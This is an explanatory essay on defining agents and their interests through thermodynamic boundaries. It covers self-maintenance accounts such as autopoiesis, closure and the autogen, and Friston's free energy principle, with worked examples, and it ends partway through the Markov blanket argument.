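# Thermodynamic boundaries as a basis for defining agents and their interests

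## What is a thermodynamic boundary, and what is it meant to explain?

A thermodynamic boundary is one that a system uses energy to maintain. The usual example is the membrane of a living cell, which separates the inside of the cell from the fluid around it, lets food and waste through, and lasts only as long as the cell keeps rebuilding it. Researchers in physics, biology, neuroscience and philosophy have proposed defining an agent, roughly, as a part of the world that maintains such a boundary between itself and its surroundings and so stays away from thermodynamic equilibrium, the inert state matter reaches when nothing drives it. Several of these researchers also derive the system's goals, or its interests, from what the boundary needs in order to last.

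A "boundary" here is the part of the world through which a system and its environment affect each other. It need not be a visible surface. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a boundary both separates a thing from other things and lets it interact with them.

The proposals address a gap in the physical description of the world. Physicists could in principle describe the motion of every molecule in a pond without mentioning that some of them make up a bacterium on its way to food. Some things in the pond seem to act while others only get pushed about, yet the same physical laws apply to both and don't distinguish between them. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) illustrates the size of this gap by comparing energies. A whispered word carries about 10^-9 joules of sound and may set millions of people travelling to another country. Pushing the same bodies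 there would take between 10^9 and 10^15 joules. The travellers supply the missing energy themselves, so their journey breaks no law of physics. But explaining the journey includes saying what they are going for, such as warmer weather, and Barandiaran doubts that standard physical causes alone can capture that part of the explanation.

Philosophers have mostly started from human agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act, and reports a standard theory on which the agent's mental states cause its actions. This works fairly well for people, but Pacherie (2026) notes in *Agency* that anyone who starts from intentional human action finds it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. The thermodynamic proposals instead start with the physics of how things persist and try to work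 up from there.

### Where it ends, whether it acts, and what it is after

Someone who asks whether a piece of matter is an agent may be asking any of three questions: where the system ends and its environment begins, whether it is an agent, and what it wants or has an interest in. Proposals often answer all three with a single definition. For example, Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines a living system as a part of the world whose boundary and interior together carry out a decision-making process that maintains the boundary. Combining the answers in this way makes it hard to see which evidence supports which part of the claim.

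Identifying where something ends does not settle whether it is an agent. A LessWrong post, *understanding agency through markov blankets*, points out that a rock has reasonably clear boundaries, generally more robust and longer-lasting than those of living beings, yet nobody sensibly calls it an agent. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires an agent to define its own individuality, to be an active source of its interactions with the environment, and to regulate those interactions according to a norm. A gas in a container fails the first condition because only the container gives it a shape. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is a clear individual and the source of the movement, but under this definition the tremor is not an action because the person does not regulate it according to a norm of their own.

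Their most useful example here is a kitten being warmed by its mother. The kitten is an individual, and the warmth is good for it because it keeps the kitten's temperature within the range it needs to survive. But the mother does the work. In this exchange the kitten benefits without acting, so one can establish what is good for a system without showing anything about its agency.

### Wants and interests

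Asking what a system is after, as with the kitten, can mean asking what it wants or what is in its interest. A *want* is a state of a system that directs its behaviour towards an outcome. An *interest* is something that makes things go better or worse for the system, whether or not the system wants it. A smoker wants a cigarette but has an interest in not smoking it. Vaccination is in a cat's interest, even if all the cat wants on the way to the vet is to get out of the basket.

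A Cambridge text on moral status explains interests in much the same way: if an individual has an interest in something, events can promote or set back that interest, and things can go well or badly for that individual. On this view, paintings and cars have no interests. People disagree about how simple a living thing can be and still have interests. Joseph Moore, writing in 2023 on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, argues that a methane-eating bacterium has an interest in methane even though it does not consciously take an interest in it. A commenter replied that rain is "bad for" a laptop in the same loose sense, and that neither laptops nor plants have a sake for which anything could be good. Moore answered that harm to a laptop always reduces to harm to somebody else, such as its owner, whereas rain can be good for a plant without being good for anything else. That does seem to distinguish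 plants from laptops, but Moore says he takes no stance on whether anyone has reason to care about the difference.

Wants and interests call for different evidence, which matters for the thermodynamic proposals. Evidence about what a system wants comes from what controls its behaviour and what it would do if circumstances changed. Identifying its interests also requires some view of what it means for that kind of thing to fare well. The physics of persistence can show what a system needs to go on existing, but the claim that going on existing is good for it requires a further premise.

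### Four test cases

Four things will serve to try out the proposals: a rock, a hurricane, a thermostat and a bacterium that swims towards food.

The rock is what Barandiaran calls a conservative structure. Chemical bonds hold it together, and it lasts without any supply of energy until something strong enough breaks it. The hurricane is a dissipative structure, a pattern that exists only while energy flows through it. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) explain that free energy passing from the warm ocean to the cold atmosphere drives the storm. They add that a hurricane moved to a different stretch of warm ocean, under equally cool air, would be doing about as well an hour later, because it depends on the energy and hardly at all on information about where it is.

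A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and turns the heating on or off. Taken literally, the definition above makes that setting a want, since it directs behaviour towards an outcome. Anyone who says a bacterium wants food merely because its movements have a target must say the same of the thermostat. But a thermostat does nothing to keep itself in existence. Barandiaran sets aside human-made machines in general because they rely on people for their design and continued existence.

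The bacterium senses where a nutrient is more concentrated and swims that way. It also builds and repairs its own membrane, and it meets all three of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency. Most people will probably expect a definition of agency to include the bacterium and exclude the rock, but many definitions do that, including some poor ones. The hurricane and the thermostat are harder to classify, because the hurricane maintains itself far from equilibrium without steering toward anything in particular, and the thermostat regulates temperature but doesn't maintain itself.

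### Entropy, equilibrium and usable energy

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system are compatible with its observed large-scale state. In Boltzmann's formula, entropy is proportional to the logarithm of that number. The general expression, which also covers arrangements with unequal probabilities p, is −Σ p ln p, measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). Multiplying by Boltzmann's constant k_B converts nats to joules per kelvin, the unit used in physics.

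A system left to itself drifts towards equilibrium, the state of highest entropy open to it, in which there is no net flow in any direction. *What is Life?* (Schrödinger, 1944) describes a slow example. A glass of pure water and a glass of sugar water stand side by side in a closed case at constant temperature. Nothing seems to happen at first, but the pure water evaporates slightly faster than the sugar water and condenses on it, until all the water is in the glass with the sugar.

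A *nonequilibrium steady state* can also look constant from outside, but its statistics stay the same only because energy or matter keeps flowing through it. For example, a thin layer of liquid heated from below organises itself into rolling columns called Bénard cells, which last as long as the heating does. A bacterium is in something like this state for much of its life, and a hurricane is in it more briefly.

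Schrödinger's book made the connection with life famous. He observed that an organism continually produces entropy and would soon reach the maximum, which is death, if it did not get rid of the surplus. He wrote that organisms feed on "negative entropy". After physicist colleagues objected, he explained in a later note that he would have discussed free energy if he had been writing for them, but feared that lay readers would not distinguish it from energy. He also conceded to the physicist F. Simon that the energy content of food matters and that a body disposes of the entropy it produces by giving off heat.

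An organism's low-entropy state is one that very few of the possible arrangements of its atoms would produce. For the bacterium *E. coli*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. But a rock also stays in a low-entropy state, because it changes so slowly. Anything distinctive about the bacterium must therefore lie in how it stays in its low-entropy state.

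*Thermodynamic free energy* is the part of a system's energy that can do work. At constant temperature and volume, the textbook formula is F = E − TS, where E is energy, T is temperature and S is entropy. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, illustrate it with a box of gas. If all the molecules move to the left, they can drive a turbine, but if they move at random with the same kinetic energy, only some of that energy can do work.

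A small example shows how distance from equilibrium turns into work. Take a particle that can sit in either of two wells of equal energy, in surroundings at temperature T. Left alone, it is equally likely to be in either well, and its entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Now suppose that some process keeps it in the left well with probability 0.9 and in the right with probability 0.1. The entropy drops to 0.325 nats. The standard measure of how far one probability distribution p lies from another distribution π is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence for short), Σ p ln(p/π), which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Here it comes to

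0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

As Kolchinsky and Wolpert explain, the most work one can extract by letting such a system relax to equilibrium is k_B T times this divergence. The particle could therefore yield up to 0.368 k_B T, or about 1.5 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K (about room temperature). The two wells have the same energy, so all this work comes from the difference in entropy.

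*Landauer's bound*, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, states that any process that lowers a system's entropy by one bit must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K. Returning the particle from even odds to 0.9 and 0.1 removes 0.531 bits, so it must release at least 0.368 k_B T of heat, exactly the work one could have extracted from the reverse change. For the *E. coli* estimate, if all the arrangements are treated as equally likely to begin with, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 1.3 × 10^-13 joules for putting the atoms in a living arrangement. The bound applies to refrigerators as much as to bacteria, and it doesn't indicate whether the order benefits the system that has it.

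The calculation is also harder to apply to real organisms than to the particle, because it compares a system with its equilibrium distribution, and an open system may not have one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a Bénard cell, which is in contact with a hot and a cold reservoir. It settles into a nonequilibrium steady state, but the formula cannot measure how far that state is from equilibrium. This is one reason they turn to a different "viability function", their term for a score of the degree to which a system still exists.

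### Surprisal, independence and Markov blankets

The remaining tools come from statistics. The *surprisal* of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under some model. In the two-well example, finding the particle on the left has a surprisal of 0.105 nats, and finding it on the right, which is rarer, has a surprisal of 2.303 nats. Entropy is the average surprisal, weighted by how often each outcome happens, which here is again 0.325 nats.

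*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces the average surprisal of another. It is zero when the two are independent. If food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and a bacterium's state reliably reflects which one, the bacterium has one bit of mutual information with the food's location.

Sometimes two variables share information only through a third. The switch in a simple thermostat is on more often on cold days, so it is correlated with the weather outside. But someone who already knows the temperature at the sensor can't predict the switch any better by also knowing the weather. Statisticians call the weather and the switch *conditionally independent* given the sensor temperature.

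Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the term *Markov blanket* in 1988 for a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables it surrounds statistically independent of everything outside. In a network of causes and effects, the smallest blanket of a variable generally consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other causes of those effects. The last group is included because two causes of the same effect can carry information about each other once the effect is known. Suppose that a lawn is wet, and that either rain or a sprinkler could have wet it. Learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, even though neither influences the other.

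Clark stresses in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the blanket fixes the state of the variable statistically, not causally. It is also not unique, since blankets can overlap and nest inside larger ones. Pearl's blanket is therefore a property of a set of variables and the probabilities over them, and it requires no membrane, energy or upkeep. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used the idea to describe the boundary between a physical system and its surroundings, a use that needs its own argument.

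### Two quantities with one name

Friston's theory relies on *variational free energy*, which despite its name is not an energy. It arises when one estimates a hidden cause from an observation. Call the observation x and the hidden cause z. A model gives the probability of each combination, p(x, z), and Bayes' rule then fixes the correct probabilities for z in the light of x, the posterior p(z|x). Working out the posterior exactly is often too laborious, so one uses an estimate q(z) and tries to improve it. The variational free energy of the estimate is

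F = −ln p(x) + KL[q(z) ‖ p(z|x)],

that is, the surprisal of the observation plus the KL divergence of the estimate from the true posterior. The divergence is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprisal. One can also compute F as the average of ln[q(z)/p(x, z)] under q, without knowing the posterior at all, and this is what makes the quantity useful in practice.

Suppose that food is near a bacterium half the time, and that a certain receptor fires with probability 0.8 if food is near and 0.2 if it is not. The receptor fires. The probability of that was 0.5, so the surprisal is 0.693 nats, and the posterior probability that food is near is 0.8. An estimate that stays at 0.5 has a divergence of 0.223 nats and hence a variational free energy of 0.916. Moving the estimate to 0.8 brings the free energy down to 0.693, and no estimate can bring it lower. Only a different observation,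 or a different model, could do that. (Nothing here supposes that bacteria do sums. The estimate may be a way of reading the cell's chemistry.)

Variational and thermodynamic free energy are different quantities. Gottwald and Braun explain that they share a name because both have the form of an average energy minus an entropy, with −ln p(x, z) taking the place of the energy in the variational case. They credit the connection to Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel, who in 1995 described a neural network called the Helmholtz machine and treated a log-likelihood as an energy by analogy with statistical mechanics. The two are also easy to confuse because the KL divergence appears in both. In the wells example, it compares a physical system's actual probabilities with those at equilibrium, and multiplying it by k_B T gives an amount of work. In the receptor example, it compares an estimate of something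 outside the cell with the best estimate available, and the result is not an amount of work that could be extracted.

*Derivation of the Variational Bayes Equations* (2019) reports that various commentators have complained that what Friston calls "thermodynamic free energy" is not the thermodynamic quantity. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) does distinguish thermodynamic free energy, which belongs to an ensemble of systems, from variational free energy, which belongs to a single system. It then derives that variational free energy is proportional to a thermodynamic *potential* for systems at nonequilibrium steady state, which is a narrower result than the shared name "free energy" suggests.

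In living things, variational and thermodynamic free energy may tend to move in opposite directions. *It is useful to analyze correlation graphs* (2022), a reply to comments on research into biological adaptation, reports one commentator's view that they do, because organisms that minimise variational free energy build and maintain physical structure, and so store thermodynamic free energy. That may hold as a general tendency, but it does not follow from the definitions. A bacterium starving in an empty pond has very little thermodynamic free energy left. Its variational free energy depends on the model used, and would also be low under a model in which empty ponds are common.

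## Does keeping itself out of equilibrium make a system an agent?

A bacterium, unlike a rock, needs a steady supply of energy because its parts keep wearing out. Several accounts of agency start from this difference and claim, roughly, that a system becomes an agent, or takes the first step towards being one, when it does the work that keeps it in existence. They differ over what sort of work counts and what else an agent needs.

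### Work and constraints

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, asked what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf. His answer, which he has said he is not sure of, is that it must be able to reproduce and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

An engine shows what a work cycle is. Take one mole of gas at 300 K in a cylinder with a piston. If the gas slowly expands to twice its volume at that temperature, it can do up to RT ln 2 of work on the piston, or about 1,729 joules, where R is the gas constant. If the same gas instead rushes into an empty chamber of equal size, it ends up in exactly the same state but does no work. The difference comes from the cylinder and piston, which act as *constraints* by leaving the gas only one way to expand, which is to push the piston.

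After the push, the piston has to go back to complete the cycle. Pushing it back at 300 K would take all 1,729 joules. But if the gas first cools to 200 K, pushing it back takes only 1,153 joules, so each cycle yields a net 576 joules. Once the gas has warmed up again, the engine is in its original state and can repeat the cycle for as long as there is somewhere hot and somewhere cold.

As Barandiaran summarises Kauffman's idea, agents channel energy to do work, and some of that work makes the constraints that channel the energy. For example, a bacterium uses some of the energy from its food to make enzymes, which then direct the release of energy from its next meal. A steam engine's cylinder also channels energy into work, but the steam does not build the cylinder.

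The requirement to reproduce is harder to defend. A hurricane plausibly completes work cycles between warm sea and cold air, and Kauffman's definition excludes it mainly because it has no offspring. But a mule has no offspring either, and a mule that walks to a water trough is surely acting on its own behalf. One could reply that the mule's cells divide, but that would make the cells agents without explaining why the mule is one. It seems better to drop reproduction and keep the loop between work and constraints. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno did roughly this. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, they treat the simplest autonomous agents as chemical systems that actively constrain their own boundary conditions to maintain themselves.

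### Networks that produce themselves

In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that a living thing is a network of processes that produces its own components, including the boundary that holds the network together. They called this *autopoiesis*, or self-production. García-Valdecasas (2021) reports in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that they took the cell as the minimal example and questioned whether anything smaller could qualify.

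Barandiaran gives a stripped-down chemical version, a protocell with three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside, W is waste, and M is a membrane molecule. Overall, each turn of the cycle uses one F and produces one W, one M and one extra A. The M molecules assemble into a membrane around the network, which keeps A, B and C from drifting apart. Once the cycle is running, it makes everything it needs except F.

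Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio made the idea more exact by stating it in terms of constraints. They define a constraint as something that affects how a process runs but stays the same while it runs. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction without being used up, though over a longer period it wears out and needs replacing. A set of constraints has *closure* if each one depends on at least one other in the set for its upkeep and helps maintain at least one other.

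In a cell, the membrane keeps enzymes and raw materials close enough together to react. Some of those enzymes make lipids, the fatty molecules that replace the ones the membrane loses, so these enzymes and the membrane depend on each other. The enzymes also wear out, and the cell's protein-making machinery replaces them. That machinery needs the membrane to hold it together and other enzymes to supply it with energy and materials. If any of these fails for long enough, the others eventually fail too. Food and waste still cross the membrane, so the cell is closed only with respect to its constraints and is open to matter and energy.

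Closure cannot be seen in a snapshot because the parts fail and recover at different speeds. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) build their theory in *A Matter of Time* around this point. They argue that constraints act, decay and regenerate on different timescales, so a description of self-production that leaves out time is incomplete.

Closure gives a reason to distinguish living cells from hurricanes. Barandiaran observes that a simple dissipative structure has only one part, the large-scale pattern, and one function, maintaining that pattern. In Bénard cells, the rolling columns in heated liquid, no type of molecule makes a special contribution. In a metabolism, different molecules do different jobs because their shapes determine what they react with.

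### Two processes that hold each other back

Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist, thinks that self-organisation is not enough to make a system an agent, even when it is chemical. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, call a process *terminal* if it runs until it can go no further, as when sugar spreads through tea or two magnets pull together. Such a process has an end state, but nothing in it works to bring that state about. A *target-directed* process heads for a state that the system's internal organisation determines. They argue that a single self-organising process, however orderly, is still terminal, because it depends on outside conditions and tends to exhaust them.

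Deacon's *autogen* is a theoretical design for the simplest system that escapes this. It combines two processes. In the first, two catalysts each speed up the other's production. On its own, this process stops when the catalysts drift apart or the raw material runs out. In the second, molecules stick together to form a closed shell, like the coat of a virus, until no loose ones remain.

Catalysis and shell formation are linked because catalysis produces shell molecules as a by-product. Shells therefore tend to form where catalysis is happening, and they trap the catalysts inside. This keeps the catalysts together but cuts off their raw material, so catalysis stops before they can disperse. If the shell breaks open near fresh raw material, catalysis restarts and produces more shell molecules, which close the shell again. Each process supplies the conditions the other needs and also limits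 it.

Once the reactions inside an intact autogen have stopped, it may remain inert, like a rock, until something breaks it. On this account, the ability to restore a lost organisation matters more than continuous activity away from equilibrium. This departs from Maturana and Varela, whose systems produce themselves all the time.

### How a norm is supposed to follow

All these accounts can support the same argument about norms. A self-maintaining system lasts only while certain processes continue, and those processes depend on what the system does, so its activity can succeed or fail. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a planet cannot fail to obey the laws of nature, whereas a cell can fail to recover from a disturbance. A cell that fails badly enough ceases to exist, so the standard for success comes from the cell's own organisation, and no designer or observer has to set it. They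 take this partly from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an organism has its own existence as a goal because it has to keep doing something to exist.

Accounts differ on what counts as working or failing. Kauffman's agent fails if it does not rebuild the constraints it needs for its next work cycle. In the protocell, B must yield M fast enough to replace decaying membrane, and the membrane must admit F slowly enough to avoid bursting but fast enough to keep the cycle running. Under closure of constraints, a part works properly when it helps maintain the rest. García-Valdecasas quotes Moreno and Mossio's version, on which citing what a system does is a legitimate way to explain why it exists. A broken autogen fails if its catalysts scatter before the shell closes.

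Varela's changing views suggest that norms do not follow automatically from organisation. In their early work, he and Maturana called living systems purposeless and held that talk of purposes belonged to an observer's description. In a paper with Andreas Weber, published in 2002 after Varela's death, he argued that life has an intrinsic purpose. García-Valdecasas reports that Ezequiel Di Paolo, a co-author of the 2009 definition of agency, regards this as a radical departure from the original theory. The relevant facts about cells had not changed, so the disagreement must be about how to interpret them.

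The argument does establish conditional statements, such as "if this protocell is to last, it must make membrane at a certain rate". Similar statements are true of a candle flame, which must have oxygen if it is to last. Such statements alone don't show that running out of oxygen is a failure *for the flame*.

García-Valdecasas argues that neither autopoiesis nor closure identifies an ultimate beneficiary, since each process in the loop only supports others. He prefers Deacon's theory, which he has helped to develop, because he thinks its linked processes form a genuine individual. But in Deacon's autogen, a shell re-forms around the catalysts, and it isn't obvious why this benefits anything when closing a simple loop does not.

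Reproduction is also a problem. A Pacific salmon dies soon after spawning. If its only norm is to go on existing, spawning is a failure, yet a biologist would call it a success. Kauffman's definition at least includes reproduction, but accounts based only on endurance need a unit larger than the individual fish, perhaps the lineage.

### Having a norm and following it

Even if a system has norms, it may not follow them. People need to avoid high levels of radiation but cannot sense it. In the terms introduced earlier, they have an *interest* in leaving a contaminated room (assuming survival is good for them) but may have no *want* that would move them to leave.

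Modellers meet this gap when they join a simulated metabolism to a rule for swimming towards food. The metabolism determines which states the cell can survive. Modellers can also grade the other states by how much extra food the cell would need to return to safety, so that the norm is no longer all or nothing. But if they have simply added the swimming rule, the cell follows the norm while swimming the same way whether or not its metabolism needs food. The gap closes only if the processes that create the need also affect the behaviour that meets it. For this reason, Barandiaran and colleagues choose a bacterium whose movement towards food depends on its metabolism as their clear case of agency. Real bacteria are mixed in this respect. *E. coli*, for example, also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot digest.

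An autogen links need to response, because breaking its shell sets off the repair. But it only repairs itself, whereas a bacterium also moves between better and worse conditions when it is in no immediate danger of falling apart.

Barandiaran and colleagues include the requirement in their full definition of an agent. They define an agent as a network of processes that meets two conditions. First, each process depends on at least one other in the network, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. Second, the network changes its exchange with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes.

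The second part took some working out. They considered saying that an agent is whatever supplies the energy for an action, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. They also considered statistical measures of which side influences the other. However, a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it are physically almost alike on the way down. What sets the diver apart is the jump. They write the idea as

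dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike, but in the third, the agent's state changes some of the conditions, p, for some period T. The diver's muscles change the conditions from those of solid ground to those of free fall, and the bird's small wing movements change how the wind carries it.

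By this standard, a cell undergoing passive osmosis is not acting, even if the osmosis benefits it. The definition also allows for agents that aren't alive, because the interdependent processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits. The paper describes its account of modulation as incomplete. One difficulty it mentions is deciding what counts as a change in the conditions and what is just another change in the variables.

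### Flames, storms and electrified beads

A candle flame is a good test of these accounts because it helps to maintain itself. Its heat melts the wax, which rises through the wick and vaporises, and the hot gas moves upwards and draws in fresh air. The flame can also light another candle. The table applies the accounts to the flame and the four earlier test cases. Most of the entries are inferences from the definitions.

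| Case | Work cycle and reproduction | Autopoiesis | Closure of constraints | Linked processes, as in the autogen | Individuality, own activity and norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hurricane | No: no reproduction | No: does not make its components | No: one pattern sustains itself | No: a single process | No: does not regulate its supplies |
| Candle flame | Doubtful: it spreads, but has no clear work cycle | No: does not make the wick or wax | Probably not | No: burns until its fuel is gone | No: does not regulate its supplies |
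| Thermostat | No | No | No | No: its designer fixes the target | No: the norm belongs to its user |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a more complex form | Yes, when it regulates its movement |

A flame probably doesn't satisfy closure, but someone could argue that it does. The hot zone drives the air current and the current feeds the hot zone, so each maintains the other. The best reply is that neither stays fixed while the flame burns, whereas an enzyme stays fixed while it catalyses a reaction. That seems right, but it means that excluding flames depends on a technical condition about timescales, not just on self-maintenance.

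Barandiaran's more intuitive reply is that a tornado disappears when the weather changes and can do nothing to survive. Its pattern lasts only as long as something else maintains its surroundings. But he accepts that the line between such systems and agents is not sharp. Supercell thunderstorms and certain chemical spots that form in reacting fluids have distinct parts and individual histories, although they are short-lived and adapt very little.

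García-Valdecasas offers another way to exclude storms from the class of agents. He holds that self-organised systems maximise the flow of energy or material through them and so undermine the conditions they depend on. This relies on the disputed principle that such systems tend towards the greatest rate of entropy production. A bacterium in a sealed dish will also eat all its food and starve, so using up supplies does not by itself distinguish flames from organisms.

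A harder case comes from the laboratory. Ecological psychologists, who study behaviour as a relation between an organism and its surroundings, put metal beads in a shallow dish of oil and applied about 26,000 volts. The beads gathered into a branching tree. Such trees repair themselves after damage, move towards sources of charge, and change shape to get past obstacles. The experimenters have suggested that a tree follows a simple norm of behaving in ways that help it persist.

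Unlike a tornado, the tree responds to changes in its surroundings, and more flexibly than an autogen does. But its formation coincides with a sharp rise in the rate of entropy production. If the beads just move towards states that dissipate energy faster, the tree's survival may be a side effect. The tree also controls only some of the relevant conditions. It affects the distribution of charge on the oil, which in turn affects the tree, but it has no effect on the voltage or the size of the dish. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour that looks like foraging needs neither life nor a membrane, but leaves open whether the dish contains an individual that the behaviour serves.

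### Robots, and the case for separate questions

The opposite complaint is that requiring self-maintenance excludes too much. A robot may find its way around a building and change its plan when someone shuts a door, yet it does not replace its own worn parts. It seems odd to call a bacterium an agent but not this robot.

Barandiaran and colleagues reply that people usually call a robot an agent because its parts hold together mechanically and it performs well by a standard that an observer or designer finds useful. The robot therefore produces neither its own unity nor the standard it is judged by. They add that if an individual always needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

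Barandiaran sets machines aside because they depend on people, but that dependence isn't enough to exclude them. A patient on an operating table depends on a surgeon and remains an individual. Unlike a robot, which makes no part of itself, the patient's body still makes its own tissue. This difference concerns where the robot's norms come from, but the robot still selects its movements by their expected results. Someone who uses "agent" for anything that does so will find the self-maintenance accounts too narrow. The allowance for non-living networks, such as self-sustaining habits, would include some future machines but not an ordinary robot.

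López-Díaz and Gershenson address both complaints by separating properties that other accounts combine. They agree that persistence is too permissive a test, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. In their scheme, *autonomy* means that a system regenerates its own constraints while matter flows through it. *Goal-directedness* means that its activity favours its continued viability. *Agency* further requires that the system use its own organisation to adjust its interactions with the environment in light of possible futures. A fourth property, *open-endedness*, is the capacity to change the variables and norms that determine what counts as viable. They do not regard these properties as successive stages, and they allow for systems that fit the order imperfectly.

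Requiring anticipation makes agency narrower than it is for Barandiaran and colleagues, since a system could maintain itself and compensate for disturbances without anticipating anything. Whether the bacterium still counts as an agent depends on how much anticipation requires. *E. coli* responds to changes in concentration over time and, as Barandiaran and colleagues remark, has no access to its own position in space. By swimming on while the concentration rises, it in effect predicts that the rise will continue, so it may anticipate in a thin sense. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose observable signs for several of these properties, but they call the list provisional, and experiments are needed to show whether the signs agree with one another. Their distinctions still make it easier to describe awkward cases, such as a robot that anticipates by planning a route but doesn't regenerate itself,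 or an autogen, which regenerates itself without anticipating.

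## How does the free energy principle derive an agent from a boundary?

Accounts based on self-maintenance start from the chemistry of things that rebuild themselves, whereas Karl Friston's free energy principle starts from the more general fact that some things stay distinct from their surroundings. According to the principle, one can describe anything that persists behind a Markov blanket as estimating what lies outside the blanket and acting to keep its own states within their usual range. If that is right, anything with such a boundary has something like perception and action, even without a metabolism or a capacity for repair.

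An earlier version of the argument held that organisms must minimise variational free energy because they would otherwise disperse. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) reversed this by offering what he called a heuristic proof that any system that exists will appear to minimise it. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) extended the argument from living things to "things" in general. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) restated it more concisely in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, where they call the principle almost tautological. In their view, experiments can test a specific model built with the principle but cannot falsify the principle itself, because it is a piece of mathematics.

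*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by a mathematician who worked with Friston, describes the free energy principle before the project began as a physicist's intuition without rigorous foundations. Some steps have since been proved, and others are now stated as explicit assumptions.

### A system with usual states

Friston represents a system and its surroundings together as a list of changing quantities, x, with the rate of change

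dx/dt = f(x) + ω.

The flow, f(x), is the systematic part of the motion. The term ω stands for random fluctuations with covariance 2Γ, so a larger Γ means more noise.

He then assumes that the whole system settles into a *steady-state density*, p(x), in which each state's probability no longer changes with time. The 2013 argument also relies on *ergodicity*, which means that, over a long enough period, the share of time the system spends in a state equals the probability of finding it there. All organisms die, so none meets this condition forever. The restatement requires only that the density stay constant over the timescale on which the thing exists.

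Once there is a steady state, a standard result from statistical physics splits the flow into parts. Writing h(x) = −ln p(x) for the surprisal of a state,

f(x) = −Γ∇h(x) + Q∇h(x) − Λ(x).

Surprisal rises fastest along the gradient ∇h, so −Γ∇h moves the system towards more probable states. Q is antisymmetric, so Q∇h is at right angles to the gradient and moves the system among equally probable states. Λ is a correction that vanishes when Q and Γ are constant. Friston compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path, with probability as the height.

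For example, take two quantities x and y, each most often near zero, with surprisal (x² + y²)/2 plus a constant and with Γ = 1. If q is the strength of the circulation, the equations are

dx/dt = −x + qy + noise

dy/dt = −y − qx + noise.

At x = 1 and y = 0, the system drifts inwards at speed 1 and sideways at speed q. It is at equilibrium if q = 0, and otherwise keeps circulating in a nonequilibrium steady state (assuming that x and y are quantities like positions or concentrations, not velocities). The system settles into the same bell-shaped distribution whatever q is, so someone who checked the values of x and y at random moments couldn't tell the two cases apart.

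This step is a proof, but it's easy to read too much into it. The system's usual states are usual because the flow leads to them, not because being usual makes them attract the system. A marble in a shaken bowl also moves, on average, towards the places where it spends most of its time.

### Inside, outside and in between

Friston next divides the states into four groups: external states η, sensory states s, active states a and internal states μ. The sensory and active states together form the blanket. The division works by ruling out certain direct influences:

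dη/dt = f_η(η, s, a) + noise

ds/dt = f_s(η, s, a) + noise

da/dt = f_a(s, a, μ) + noise

dμ/dt = f_μ(s, a, μ) + noise.

External states do not directly affect the active or internal ones, and internal states do not directly affect the sensory or external ones. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* illustrates this with a bacillus, treating its membrane as the sensory states and the filaments beneath it as the active states. The names come from biology, but the definitions concern only which states influence which. A thermostat fits them about as well, with the room as the external state, the sensor as the sensory state, the controller as the internal state and the heater as the active state.

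The division is an assumption. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* says researchers use the blanket to "stipulatively individuate" a system. In 2013 Friston argued that blankets are almost inevitable, because short-range forces prevent distant parts of a system from affecting each other directly. Researchers dispute how far this holds for real systems.

The argument then needs internal and external states to be independent once one knows the state of the blanket. In terms of surprisal, the condition is

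∂²h/∂η∂μ = 0.

In other words, once one fixes the blanket, a change in the internal state makes no difference to how surprising any external state is. One might expect this to follow from the lack of direct influence, but it doesn't always. Suppose that the outside drives a sensor, the sensor drives the inside, and nothing feeds back:

dη/dt = −η + noise

ds/dt = η − s + noise

dμ/dt = s − μ + noise.

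With equal noise (Γ = 1) in each line, the external and internal states have a covariance of 0.25. Given the sensor's current state, their covariance is −0.042, when it should be zero. This is because the internal state reflects the sensor's slightly earlier states, which carry information about the external state that the sensor's current state lacks.

The restatement excludes such cases with a footnote requiring that no circulation couple the active and internal states to the sensory and external ones. The one-way sensor breaks this condition. At this point, Friston and colleagues have proved independence only for a restricted class of systems, which leaves out a very simple way of sensing.

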